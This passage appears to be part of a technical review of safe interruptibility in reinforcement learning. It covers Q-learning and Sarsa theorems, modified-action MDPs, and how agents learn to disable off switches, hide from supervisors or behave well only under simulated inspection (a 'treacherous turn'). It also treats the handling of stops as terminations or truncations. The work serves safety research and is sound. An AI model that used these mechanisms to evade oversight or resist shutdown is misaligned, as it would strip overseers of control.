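The assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other excludes anything irreversible, such as permanent shutdown or a broken arm. The theorems also assume finitely many states. In deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network estimates the values, the number of states may technically be finite, but a robot with a camera will hardly ever see the same image twice, so almost every state has a visit count of 1. Under the square-root schedule with c′ = 1, the robot would ignore almost every interruption signal, no matter how long it ran.

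The most important assumption to fail is that the agent stores its values in a lookup table. In a table, updating the value of idling doesn't change the value of working. In a network the two estimates share parameters, so thousands of forced idle steps could lower the estimate for working, or the estimates for similar states elsewhere. Approximating the values can also destroy the contraction that the convergence proofs rely on, according to *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (2026). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among common pitfalls the belief that guarantees for tables carry over to networks. Instability can arise when an algorithm combines approximation, off-policy data and targets built from its own estimates, a combination known as the deadly triad. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes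 Baird's classic 1995 counterexample, in which the parameters grow without bound with only six states.

Sarsa fails the interruptibility test, but it is more stable than Q-learning when used with function approximation. Gordon showed in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* that the parameters of approximate Sarsa may oscillate but can't diverge. Q-learning has no such general guarantee, and its data become more off-policy the more often people override the agent.

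*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports conditions under which deep Q-learning converges to the true values, including that the network can represent them exactly. If those conditions held and the data still covered the overridden actions, the reasoning behind Theorem 14 should also apply to deep Q-learning, but in practice one can rarely check either requirement. Deep Q-learning also tends to overestimate values, because the maximum in the target favours estimates that are too high. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) treats this problem as one of several sources of instability. An agent gets few chances to correct an overestimate for an action that people keep overriding, so this error could lead it towards interruptions.

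Bounded rewards are easy to arrange. Shrinking learning rates are less common, since many deep-learning systems keep the rate constant or eventually stop lowering it, so the estimates never fully settle. Langlois and Everitt suspect that a fixed learning rate is why individual runs of Virtual Sarsa alternated between disabling an off switch and leaving it alone in one of their experiments.

The last assumption is that interruptions depend only on the current state. Orseau and Armstrong say they assume this mainly to simplify the proofs, and that interruptions could also depend on the past. A more serious problem arises when the supervisor knows something the agent can't observe. Suppose the warehouse robot can't see the weather, and carrying a box earns a reward of 1 in dry weather and −1 in rain. If it rains half the time, the average reward is 0. But if a supervisor stops the robot on 90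 per cent of rainy trips, only one in eleven of its completed trips is rainy, and it estimates the value of carrying at 0.82. As θ approaches 1, so does the estimate. Q-learning has no protection against this, because the supervisor's choices have filtered the data. Including the button signal in the robot's state would fix the problem in this example, since the robot could then learn separate values for carrying with and without the signal.

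The theorems do not cover policy-gradient methods. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists them with Sarsa as not safely interruptible and adds, citing Orseau and Armstrong, that a simple modification can sometimes help. But Orseau and Armstrong prove this only for Sarsa and leave policy search open. Their modification can't be applied to the basic policy-gradient method, which has no next-action estimate to replace. That method makes an action more or less probable according to all the reward that followed it, and after an override that total includes the consequences of the imposed behaviour.

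## Learning when the executed action differs from the chosen one

In Orseau and Armstrong's framework, interruptions can depend on the agent's situation and history, but not on its policy. Some supervisors do examine the policy. They may test a robot's software in a simulator before letting it near people, or inspect a neural network's internal activations and stop the agent if something looks wrong. Langlois and Everitt model these cases with what they call the modified-action Markov decision process.

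A Markov decision process is the standard formal description of a reinforcement-learning task. It consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount and a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state from the current state and action alone. Langlois and Everitt add an action selection function,

Pᴬ(a | π, s),

which is the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. Here π means the whole policy, including what the agent would do in states it isn't in. If nobody modifies the agent's actions, Pᴬ(a | π, s) is just π(a | s). For interruptions that depend only on the current state, the 2016 scheme is the special case in which Pᴬ is the interruptible policy INTᶿ(π).

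The model also covers unintended modifications, such as when a worn motor no longer carries out some commands or when compressing a policy to fit on small hardware introduces errors.

### Four objectives that stop agreeing

Different reinforcement-learning algorithms are designed to satisfy different equations. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the choice of equation hardly matters because all the usual ones lead to an optimal policy. Langlois and Everitt show that these equations lead to different policies when something modifies the agent's actions.

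**Reward maximisation** looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

π = argmax E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … | π].

Evolution strategies try many slightly different policies, measure the total reward of each and move towards the ones that scored best. Every override affects the total reward, so the method favours the policies that earn the most with the overrides in place.

**Bellman optimality** is the objective behind Q-learning:

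Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[maxₓ Q(s′, x)], and π(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, a).

Pᴬ does not appear in these equations, so their solution is the optimal policy for a world without modifications. This extends the 2016 result for Q-learning to modifications that depend on the whole policy, as long as the agent keeps executing every action in every state.

**The policy value** is the objective behind Sarsa:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)], and again π(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, a).

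Sarsa has two versions, because the next action a′ in its update can be either the one the agent chooses or the one it executes. If a′ comes from the agent's policy π, the solution is again the optimal policy for the unmodified world. This version is Safe Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt call Virtual Sarsa. If a′ comes from Pᴬ, the distribution of executed actions, the result is ordinary Sarsa, which they call Empirical Sarsa.

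Empirical Sarsa accounts for modifications to future actions but not to the current one. Its value for an action is the expected return from executing that action now and being subject to modifications afterwards. But the agent picks the action with the highest value as if it were certain to execute that action. This is why the Sarsa agent in the two-state example avoided the state where people made it idle, but still assigned a higher value to working than to idling once there.

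The equations for Empirical Sarsa may also have no solution. Langlois and Everitt give an example with one state, three actions and a discount of 0.9. Action 1 gives a reward of 2 and ends the task, action 2 gives −2 and ends it, and action 3 gives 1 and returns the agent to the same state. If the policy picks action 3 with certainty, the agent executes action 2 instead. For an agent that always picks action 1, action 3 is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the agent should switch to action 3. Action 3 is also worth more than 2 under any policy that mixes actions 1 and 3. But once the agent picks action 3 with certainty, that action is worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so the agent should switch back to action 1. No policy is therefore optimal under its own action values, and the proof that Empirical Sarsa converges applies only where a solution exists.

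### Avoiding oversight and passing inspection

An agent can escape modifications that cost it reward in two ways. It can steer towards states with less oversight, for example by hiding from the supervisor or disabling an off switch in advance. Langlois and Everitt say that a learning algorithm that favours such policies has an *adversarial state incentive*. The agent can also change its policy so that the supervisor doesn't step in, by choosing actions that don't trigger a constraint or by having a network that looks harmless on inspection. They say that an algorithm that favours these policies has an *adversarial policy incentive*.

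| Objective | Typical algorithm | Steers towards less oversight? | Shapes its policy to pass inspection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | No | No |
| Policy value, own next action | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Policy value, executed next action | Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |

"Yes" means that the objective favours such behaviour whenever it increases reward. The agent can learn the behaviour from the resulting rewards without knowing anything about the supervisor. *Discovering Agents* (2022) makes this explicit by redrawing the model as a causal graph. In that version, the agent cannot base a decision on whether someone will override it this time, but its decision rule can adapt to how overrides work in general.

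An algorithm that ignores modifications to its actions doesn't learn to avoid a supervisor's overrides, but it also doesn't learn to avoid damaging its own motors if the damage shows up as commands that no longer work. Control engineers tend to regard ignoring modifications as a defect. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, study filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, and warn that the filtered policy is in general not guaranteed to be optimal if the learning method disregards the filter.

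### The Simulation-Oversight experiment

Langlois and Everitt tested the four objectives in a small environment with a flawed reward function and an imperfect supervisor. The agent starts in a state called Choice, where it decides whether to do a task in simulation (Sim) or in reality (Real). One time in ten it ends up in the other place, which ensures that it sees both. It takes one action wherever it ends up, and then the episode ends. Completing the task properly earns 0 in Sim and 2 in Real. Exploiting the flaw in the reward function earns 1 in Sim and 3 in Real. Aborting earns −3 in either place.

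Whenever the agent enters Real, the supervisor first simulates its policy in Sim. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor makes the real one abort. Otherwise the real agent acts freely. The chance that it gets to exploit the flaw in Real is therefore

(1 − π(Exploit | Sim)) × π(Exploit | Real),

which depends on what the policy does in a different state.

Each algorithm was trained in 100 runs of 10 million steps, and all of an algorithm's runs ended with the same policy. The evolution strategy was UH-CMA-ES, which is designed for noisy scores. The average rewards below follow from the environment's rules when the agent does not explore.

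| Algorithm | Choice | In Sim | In Real | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Sim | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| UH-CMA-ES | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |
| *Honest policy, for comparison* | Real | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

The Q-learning agent estimates that going to Real is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, and this estimate stays the same even though the supervisor stops the agent in almost every episode. The agent can learn that exploiting the flaw in Real earns 3 because it explores 10 per cent of the time. The supervisor includes this randomness when it simulates the policy, so about one simulation in fifteen shows no exploit, and the supervisor then lets the real agent act.

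Empirical Sarsa's estimates include the forced aborts, so the agent learns to stay in Sim, where nobody checks it. It doesn't learn to behave well there, because that would lower its reward in Sim from 1 to 0. The benefit would come in other episodes, when the supervisor let it act in Real, and its table has no entry that could record this. UH-CMA-ES scores whole policies, so its agent does learn to behave well in Sim and exploit the flaw in Real, but it needed orders of magnitude more experience.

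All three value-based algorithms started with the honest policy because of the order in which they broke ties, and then learned policies that earned less reward. Langlois and Everitt take this as evidence against the common assumption that reinforcement learning always produces reward-maximising behaviour.

They argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are still preferable, because these agents make the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor, while the evolved policy hides it. They liken that policy to a "treacherous turn", in which an agent cooperates during testing to be allowed into a situation where more is at stake.

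I find no reason in the experiment to describe the agents that get caught as honest. They would exploit the flaw on every visit if the supervisor left.

They are useful here because the supervisor can recognise the exploit and block it with little effort. If the supervisor missed one visit in ten, they would exploit the flaw in Real on those visits, whereas the evolved policy exploits it on every visit.

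### Why the on-policy label does not predict the outcome

*AI Safety Gridworlds* attributes the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning to Sarsa being on-policy and Q-learning being off-policy. But in Simulation-Oversight, three on-policy methods learned three different policies, and one of them, Virtual Sarsa, exactly matched off-policy Q-learning. The action whose value goes into the update target is a better guide to what a method will learn than whether the method is on-policy or off-policy.

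Even Q-learning takes a modification into account if the log records the chosen action instead of the executed one. A designer can therefore log the executed action when a supervisor overrides the agent, and the chosen action when the modification is damage the agent should avoid. But Langlois and Everitt point out that this works only when the modification depends on what the policy does in the current state. Logging the chosen action can't make the supervisor in Simulation-Oversight an ordinary part of the environment, because that supervisor reacts to what the agent would do in Sim.

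### Which action a policy gradient should credit

The basic policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, changes the policy's parameters after each action in proportion to

G · ∇ log π(a | s),

where G is the return that followed and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes action a more probable. After an override, a could be the chosen action or the executed one.

Suppose an agent makes a single decision between working, which earns 1, and idling, which earns 0. It chooses each with probability 0.5, and a supervisor forces it to idle in 90 per cent of cases. The policy's parameter is the log-odds of working, so ∇ log π is +0.5 for working and −0.5 for idling. Without a supervisor, the average gradient towards working would be 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25.

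If the update credits the chosen action, the push falls to 0.025, because the agent earns a reward only a tenth of the times it chooses to work. Learning is slower but goes in the right direction. But at earlier steps the return now includes the forced idling, so the agent learns to avoid situations where people interrupt it. Crediting the chosen action follows the true gradient of the reward the agent gets with overrides in place, so it moves the agent towards maximising that reward.

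Crediting the executed action gives the same 0.025 here, but only because idling earns exactly 0. Suppose the designers add 2 to both rewards, which leaves working just as much better than idling. The push from the chosen action stays at 0.025. The push from the executed action becomes

0.05 × 3 × 0.5 − 0.95 × 2 × 0.5 = −0.875.

The agent now learns to idle, in effect imitating the supervisor's overrides, because it idled most of the time and received a positive reward each time. Most implementations subtract a baseline, an estimate of the average reward, before updating. With the exact average of 2.05, the update is +0.0475, again in the right direction, but a baseline more than about 0.11 too low reverses it.

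Importance sampling can remove the interruption's effect from this step. If the designers multiply each update by π(a | s) / Pᴬ(a | π, s) for the executed action, the push returns to 0.25 whatever constant they add. To do this, they need to know how likely each override was. The rare uninterrupted cases also get a weight of 10, which makes learning noisy. The returns credited to earlier actions need the same correction.

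Updating on the chosen action gives the true gradient only if the override depends on nothing but the state and that action. In Simulation-Oversight the override depends on the rest of the policy, which REINFORCE would not account for. An agent trained with REINFORCE would learn to exploit the flaw in Sim, where doing so earns more reward. It would then learn that Real ends in forced aborts and stay in Sim, as it would with Empirical Sarsa. The agent would have a reason to behave well in the supervisor's simulation if the log included that simulation as part of the episode and the update credited the simulated action with the reward that followed in Real. Designers who train on the outcomes of whole episodes, as some do with language models, therefore need to check whether the training data includes inspections.

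Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE only in an appendix, on a task with three actions that give rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The modification there favours whichever actions the policy makes least likely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best action and earned −0.46 on average. The evolution strategy put most of its probability on the worst action and earned 0.55. REINFORCE neither ignored the modification nor exploited it. It split its choices almost evenly between the actions worth 1 and 0, and earned −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of this behaviour to future work.

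### Tests in actor-critic methods

Most current policy-gradient methods are actor-critic methods, which train a policy (the actor) together with a value estimate (the critic). Since 2021, the closest tests of how agents learn when the executed action differs from the chosen one have come from research on safety filters, programs that replace an agent's unsafe actions before it executes them.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared ways of recording an action that a safety filter has replaced. They tested five algorithm variants, including PPO, TD3 and SAC, on simulated pendulum balancing and quadrotor stabilisation, with ten random seeds each. On the quadrotor, crediting the executed action helped when the filter moved an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, but hurt when it substituted an unrelated safe action, which is closer to what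 an interruption does. The harm was clearest in PPO, an on-policy method whose updates assume that the data come from the current policy. They suggest that the policy is less likely to have produced a substituted action itself, and recommend crediting the executed action only in off-policy methods. This fits the calculation above, where the problem comes from crediting a policy with actions it rarely chooses.

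Crediting the chosen action and subtracting a penalty whenever the filter intervened gave the best results and the fewest interventions. Fewer interventions are desirable when the filter computes a quadrotor's physical limits. But if the filter were a person with a stop button, the same penalty would train the agent to avoid being stopped.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares treating such a filter as part of the environment with treating it as part of the policy. For A2C, an actor-critic method whose critic estimates only the value of states, both versions credit the chosen action, and the paper proves that their updates are identical from the same starting point. For TD3, whose critic also takes the action as input, the versions differ. Treating the filter as part of the policy means calculating how a small change in the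 chosen action would change the executed one, and some training runs failed to converge. On three of four tasks, the version with the filter in the environment clearly did better until the researchers added penalties or similar corrections.

They trace the difficulty to "action aliasing". When a filter maps many unsafe actions to the same safe one, they all have the same result, so an accurate critic rates them equally. These ratings then give no direction for adjusting the actor's choice. A stop button is the extreme case, because every chosen action leads to the same imposed one. While someone holds the button down, the agent learns nothing about which action to choose, but it can still learn to avoid the states where people press it.

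*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the critic should be trained on executed actions, because a critic trained only on chosen actions does not match the physical transitions. This conflicts less with Markgraf and colleagues than it seems to, because a critic trained on chosen actions can correctly estimate the result of submitting those actions to the filter, even though it misestimates what they would do by themselves.

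Even when designers record the executed action, whether the agent takes the filter into account depends on the next action used in the critic's target. In TD3, this is normally the actor's own choice. If designers leave that unchanged, the target has the same form as in Virtual Sarsa, and the agent should learn as if the filter were absent. If they pass the next action through the filter too, the target is Empirical Sarsa's, and future overrides lower the value of the actions that lead to them. This follows from Langlois and Everitt's equations, though their proofs cover only the tabular case. The filter benchmarks can't confirm it, because they measure reward and interventions with the filter in place and include no switch that the agent could disable.

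## Ending, cutting off and pausing an episode

When a supervisor ends an episode, the agent's record stops in the middle of the task, whereas it continues after an override. The learning rule still needs a value for the last state the agent reached. The theorems on overridden actions don't supply one, because they assume that the agent always continues from its current state.

### Two ways to count the lost future

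Designers can record the stop as a termination, which means that no further reward was possible, or as a truncation, which means that the task would have gone on. The update targets for the last step are

termination: r

truncation: r + γV(s′)

where r is the last reward and V(s′) is the agent's current estimate of the value of the state it had reached. In Q-learning, V(s′) is the highest action value in that state. The usual term for filling in unseen rewards with the agent's own estimates is bootstrapping. Checkmate is a termination, while a simulator's limit of 1,000 steps is usually a truncation.

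Suppose a robot earns 1 at every step, the discount is 0.9, and after each step there is a 20 per cent chance that someone ends the episode. If the designers record these stops as terminations, the value of the robot's state satisfies

V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × V, and so V = 1 / 0.28 ≈ 3.6.

Recording the interruptions as truncations gives V = 1 + 0.9V = 10, the state's value if nobody ever stopped the robot. Recording them as terminations has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.72.

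This affects Q-learning as much as Sarsa, since a fifth of the updates now count the future as zero.

Suppose the robot could move to a second room, where nobody ever stops it but its reward is only 0.5 a step, giving that room a value of 5. With truncation the robot stays where it is, but with termination it moves, and it would do so for any reward above 0.36 a step.

With a reward of −1 a step, the robot's state is worth −3.6 under termination and −10 under truncation, so under termination the robot gains when someone stops it. If the second room gives a reward of −0.5 a step, it is worth −5. A robot trained with termination will choose the first room, despite its larger penalty per step, because people there stop it and the penalties end.

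### The sign rule

Recording a stop as a termination replaces γV(s′), the discounted value of the next state, with zero. An agent whose expected future reward is positive loses that amount when stopped, so it has an incentive to avoid the stop, while an agent whose expected future reward is negative has an incentive to seek it.

The same agent can lose from being stopped in some states and gain from it in others. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 20, and there is no discounting. An agent 5 steps from the goal can still expect a return of 15, so ending the episode there would lower its return. If it is 30 steps away, it can expect −10, and its best outcome is to be stopped immediately and receive 0 from then on.

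In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a version of the rule for an idealised agent that knows its environment and maximises expected reward. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions, and show that for such an agent this is equivalent to a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. If all rewards are zero or positive, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death, provided some other action has a value above zero. If all rewards are negative, it takes an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available.

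Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best in an endless task, but it can when the task may terminate. Designers who shift their rewards for convenience may therefore unintentionally change how the agent responds to stops. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this effect deliberately, as a tripwire that would lead an agent to shut itself down once it became capable enough to do so. They add that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

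An agent can also learn about its task from the way an episode ends when the designers hide the reward. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes training agents on human judgements alone. The researchers found that the usual endings, such as a simulated robot falling over, revealed information about the task, so they removed all variable-length episodes.

### Evidence from time limits

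Most of the evidence on termination and truncation comes from research on time limits. Researchers often cut training episodes off after a fixed number of steps so that the agent restarts and sees more varied situations. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) write that treating these cut-offs as terminations is a common mistake. If the time limit is part of the task, they recommend including the remaining time in the agent's state. If the limit is only used for training, they recommend bootstrapping from the last state.

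Pardo and colleagues' simplest test is a grid with a reward of 50 for reaching a goal in one corner and 20 for reaching a goal in the opposite corner. Each move gives a reward of -1, standing still gives 0, and the episode ends after three steps. They trained three Q-learning agents from random starting squares. The standard agent, which treated the time limit as a termination and wasn't given the remaining time, always headed for the nearer goal, even when it had too little time to get there. An agent that was given the remaining time stood still in those cases. The agent that bootstrapped at the limit learned to go for the more rewarding goal, which is the best policy without a time limit. By their formula, a square two moves from the larger goal has a value of about 31 for the standard agent and 47.5 for the agent that bootstraps.

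They also trained simulated walking and hopping robots with PPO, using ten random seeds per task. Training episodes lasted 300 steps and test episodes up to a million. Bootstrapping at the time limit clearly outperformed standard PPO. They report that one hopper trained on 200-step episodes kept hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps and test episodes 1,000, and bootstrapping again helped greatly.

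As a side effect of being given the time remaining, the hopper learned to throw itself forward just before the limit to gain some distance, since the fall that followed no longer counted. An agent given the time of a scheduled stop could likewise learn to disregard what happens afterwards if its designers record the stop as a termination.

Pardo and colleagues say that bootstrapping is valid for any early end that is not part of the environment, which would include a supervisor's stop. But they tested only time limits, which don't depend on what the agent is doing, whereas a supervisor usually stops an agent because of where it is or what it is about to do.

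### Separate flags in the software

Much of the confusion came from Gym, a widely used library of training environments. After each step, it returned a single flag, "done", for whether the episode was over. Information about the cause was available elsewhere, but many programmers didn't know about it. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains why Gym 0.26 and its successor, Gymnasium, replaced the flag with two, "terminated" and "truncated". In July 2022 the developers checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a deep version of Q-learning), and only one handled the difference correctly. They rejected solutions that would have let old programs run unchanged, because those programs would have kept ignoring the difference without any error message.

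The correction is small. The Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* gives the old and new targets as

old: reward + (1 − done) × γ × next value

new: reward + (1 − terminated) × γ × next value

Under Gymnasium's definitions, a supervisor's stop is a truncation because its cause lies outside the task. The library can't detect this, so whoever programs the stop button has to set the `truncated` flag.

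### When the stop is supposed to count

Sometimes people want an agent to learn from its stops. A passenger who keeps ending rides in a self-driving car is probably uncomfortable, and the designers may not know how to put comfort into the reward. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model an outside observer who keeps a running total C of costs that the agent can't see and ends the episode with probability

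1 / (1 + e^(b − C)).

The constant b sets the observer's patience. With b = 3, the chance that the observer ends the episode at each step is about 5 per cent when there are no costs and 50 per cent once the costs add up to 3. The agent estimates the costs from the steps at which the observer did and didn't end the episode.

After a stop, the agent earns nothing for the rest of the episode. Tennenholtz and colleagues say that avoiding termination therefore aligns with maximising reward, because the agent can collect more in a longer episode. This holds because their model restricts rewards to between 0 and 1. With negative rewards, the agent would learn to make the passenger end the episode.

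Their practical method, TermPG, is a policy-gradient algorithm that uses the predicted chance that the episode continues after each step as its discount. They tested it in a driving game where the agent earns reward by overtaking other cars. In one version, the observer disliked the agent collecting coins. In the other, five people marked the points in recorded drives where they would have stopped the car, and a model trained on 512 of these stops simulated the passenger. The table gives average rewards over five runs, with standard deviations of up to 1.7.

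| Method | Hidden dislike of coins | Stops modelled on people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Fixed penalty for each stop | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| TermPG without the survival discount | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The advantage over a fixed penalty is clear in the coin task but within the noise in the other. TermPG is the opposite of a safely interruptible agent, because it learns to predict what makes people stop it and avoids doing that. The game gave the agent no way to distract the passenger, but if it had, TermPG would presumably have assigned that action a low penalty, just as it would a smoother ride.

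*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar discount. When the agent breaks a rule, the algorithm gives less weight to the agent's future rewards, but the simulator keeps running. The algorithm still bootstraps at time limits.

### Emergency stops recorded as truncations

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) provides more direct evidence about stops by a supervisor. The researchers took policies that imitated an expert and fine-tuned them using emergency stops, which a simulated expert triggered when an action was too much worse than the best one. Their method normally gives a reward of −1 for each stop while keeping the agent close to its original policy.

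As a check, Pronovost and colleagues set the reward for stops to zero in a lunar-landing task, which should have left the policy unchanged. But when they recorded the stops as terminations, the lander still learned to avoid them, and its success rate collapsed. They explain that an agent can't collect the other terms in its objective once the episode has ended, and that this loss outweighs everything else. They therefore record stops as truncations, so that the target after a stop is −1 + γV(s′). The designers can then choose how strongly a stop deters the agent, including not at all.

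The same problem can distort the evaluation of a finished policy. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) describes "truncation bias" in tests of robot arms, where evaluators treat an attempt that ran out of time as one that would never have succeeded, which makes the policy look worse than it is.

### Pauses

Designers could record a pause as a termination, ignore it or count the time that passed. Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, compare these options for a one-tenth-scale racing car that learns on a real track. After each collision, a fixed controller takes over and steers the car back to a position from which it can drive. Their update target is

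r + γᴸV(s″),

where s″ is the state after the recovery and L is 1 plus the number of recovery steps. The recovery steps themselves earn zero. Otherwise, the driving policy would lose reward when the controller reversed away from a wall.

Recording collisions as terminations adds what Honda and colleagues call a "hidden collision penalty", which is not in the reward function. It equals the discounted value of all driving after the recovery, so the error is larger when the recovery is quicker. Setting L to 1 ignores the time lost to recovery, which they say overestimates the value after a collision and makes learning unstable. They report that their method learned to drive faster than methods with conventional value updates, both in simulation and on the physical car.

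For a collision, the lost time is a real cost, and the car should learn to avoid it. A supervisor's pause is different. In the earlier example, suppose that each stop is a pause of five steps. Counting the time gives

V = 1 + (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9⁶)V, and so V ≈ 5.8.

This value lies between 3.6 for termination and 10 for truncation, so the agent still has a reason to avoid places where people pause it. If every step gave a reward of −1, the agent would have a reason to seek pauses. To remove both incentives, the designers have to set L to 1 and bootstrap from the state in which the pause began. If other robots took all the boxes during the pause, bootstrapping from the later state would attribute the loss to the agent's last action before the pause.

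### When the estimate at the cut-off is wrong

Truncation depends on the accuracy of the estimate V(s′), and a supervisor's stops can prevent the agent from ever improving that estimate. If someone stops a robot every time it reaches the top of a staircase, the robot's value table keeps its initial value for that state, as happened to Q-learning with a button that always works. If that value is 0, truncation has the same effect as termination, and if it is too high, the robot learns to seek the stop.

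A neural network would instead estimate the value of an unvisited state from states that look similar, and the top of a staircase may look like any other floor. The robot could then learn that rolling up to the edge is fine, because the stops prevented the falls that would have taught it to avoid the edge. A safely interruptible robot should still keep away from stairs.

Pronovost and colleagues measured the effect of stops that hide part of the task. When they added random false stops to the lunar-landing task, frequent enough to interrupt 90 per cent of full-length episodes, the success rate fell from 99 to 91 per cent. When the stops were frequent enough to interrupt 99 per cent, it fell to 61 per cent. Missed stops did much less harm. Even when the simulated expert failed to react 99 per cent of the time, the success rate was 95 per cent.

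In a simulator, designers can start some episodes beyond the point where people intervene, or let an interrupted episode continue. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the second approach for time limits and calculates how many extra steps are needed. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount of 0.9, 44 extra steps bring the error below 0.1. This requires a simulator, because a real robot at the top of a staircase could fall if it continued.

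Even with a good value estimate, the program may apply it to the wrong state. Many simulators reset automatically, so the state they log after a cut-off is the first state of the next episode. If the learning rule bootstraps from that state, the agent learns as if being stopped returned it to the start, which makes stopping attractive whenever its current prospects are worse than those at the start. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), on training simulated legged robots with SAC, fixes this by saving the last observation before the reset. Saving that observation's estimated value instead would be simpler, but SAC learns from old data, so the saved value would become outdated as the critic changed.

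Targets that add up several rewards need more care. *rl-triton* (2026), a software library for calculating them, ends the sum at both terminations and truncations so that it includes no rewards from the next episode. At a truncation, the program using the library has to supply separately the value of the rewards that would have followed. If that value is 10 too high and the discount factor is 0.9, a one-step method has an error of 9 in the target for the last step only. A method that sums all rewards up to the cut-off also has errors of 8.1, 7.3 and so on in the targets for the steps before it.

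REINFORCE has no value estimate to add. In the example with a reward of 1 a step, an episode that someone stops after three steps therefore has a return of 2.71. The average return over episodes of all lengths is 3.6, the same as under termination, whichever flag the designers set. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) reports a related effect in language-model agents, where cutting episodes off too early reduced the credit for useful early actions.

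### Discarding interrupted episodes

Training only on uninterrupted episodes would spare designers all these decisions, but it would bias the data. If supervisors tend to stop episodes that are going badly, the rest will look too good, as with the rainy deliveries that a supervisor filtered out of the warehouse robot's data. Even when the stops have nothing to do with what the agent is doing, longer episodes are more likely to be interrupted and therefore discarded.

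Suppose a cleaning job takes one hour half of the time and earns 1, and takes three hours the other half and earns 6. Its average reward is 3.5. In any given hour there is a 50 per cent chance that someone needs the room and ends the episode. Half of the short jobs finish, but only one in eight of the long ones do, so the average reward over the completed episodes is 2. Another job that always takes an hour and earns 3 would look better by this measure, although it earns less on average when neither job is interrupted.

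Statistical reweighting can correct this. If each surviving short job counts twice and each surviving long job eight times, the average is 3.5 again. *PS-PPO* (2026) uses the same idea to train language models on shortened responses. The designers need to know each kind of episode's chance of survival, and that chance must be above zero. If a supervisor always stops a certain kind of episode, reweighting can't correct for the loss because no episodes of that kind survive.

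Martin and colleagues describe an extreme case of survivorship bias in AIXI, an idealised agent that starts out not knowing its environment. AIXI can never observe its own death, so as it survives longer, its estimate of the chance of dying at the next step tends to zero, whatever the true risk. A robot trained only on uninterrupted episodes could similarly learn that accidents don't happen, if the interruptions had prevented them.

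One-step methods can learn from every step before an episode is stopped, because each is a valid observation. They only have to skip the jump back to the start. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) describes experiments in which the agent returned to the start at random moments and the learning rule made no update for the jump. For agents that store their values in a table, this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. However, the resets were equally likely everywhere. If a supervisor always steps in at the same place, the agent gets no data on what lies beyond it.

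## Tests in gridworlds and simple simulated tasks

A gridworld is a small board on which an agent moves from square to square. It is simple enough for researchers to work out the best behaviour by hand and compare it with a trained agent's. To test interruptibility, they usually add a way of disabling the interruptions and check whether the agent learns to use it. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which introduced the best-known test of this kind, describes such tasks as minimal safety checks. An algorithm that misbehaves on a tiny board is unlikely to be safe in a real warehouse, but one that passes may still be unsafe because the tests can't rule out every problem.

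### The off-switch gridworld

In the off-switch gridworld, the agent has to cross a warehouse to reach a goal. The direct route runs through a narrow corridor, where people often need to switch the agent off to keep it from colliding with other workers. One square in the corridor is an interruption cell. When the agent enters it, it has a 50 per cent chance of being held there until the episode ends. A button elsewhere on the board disables the interruption, but stepping on it makes the route longer. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 50 and ends the episode. Episodes last at most 100 steps.

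If the direct route takes n steps, an agent that leaves the button alone earns 50 − n half the time and −100 the other half. Its expected return is

½(50 − n) + ½(−100) = −25 − n/2.

If the detour adds d steps, an agent that presses the button always earns 50 − n − d. For example, with a direct route of 8 steps and a detour that adds 4, the expected return is −29 without pressing the button and 38 with it. Pressing the button would still give a higher return if the detour added 70 steps, so an agent that maximises reward will press it.

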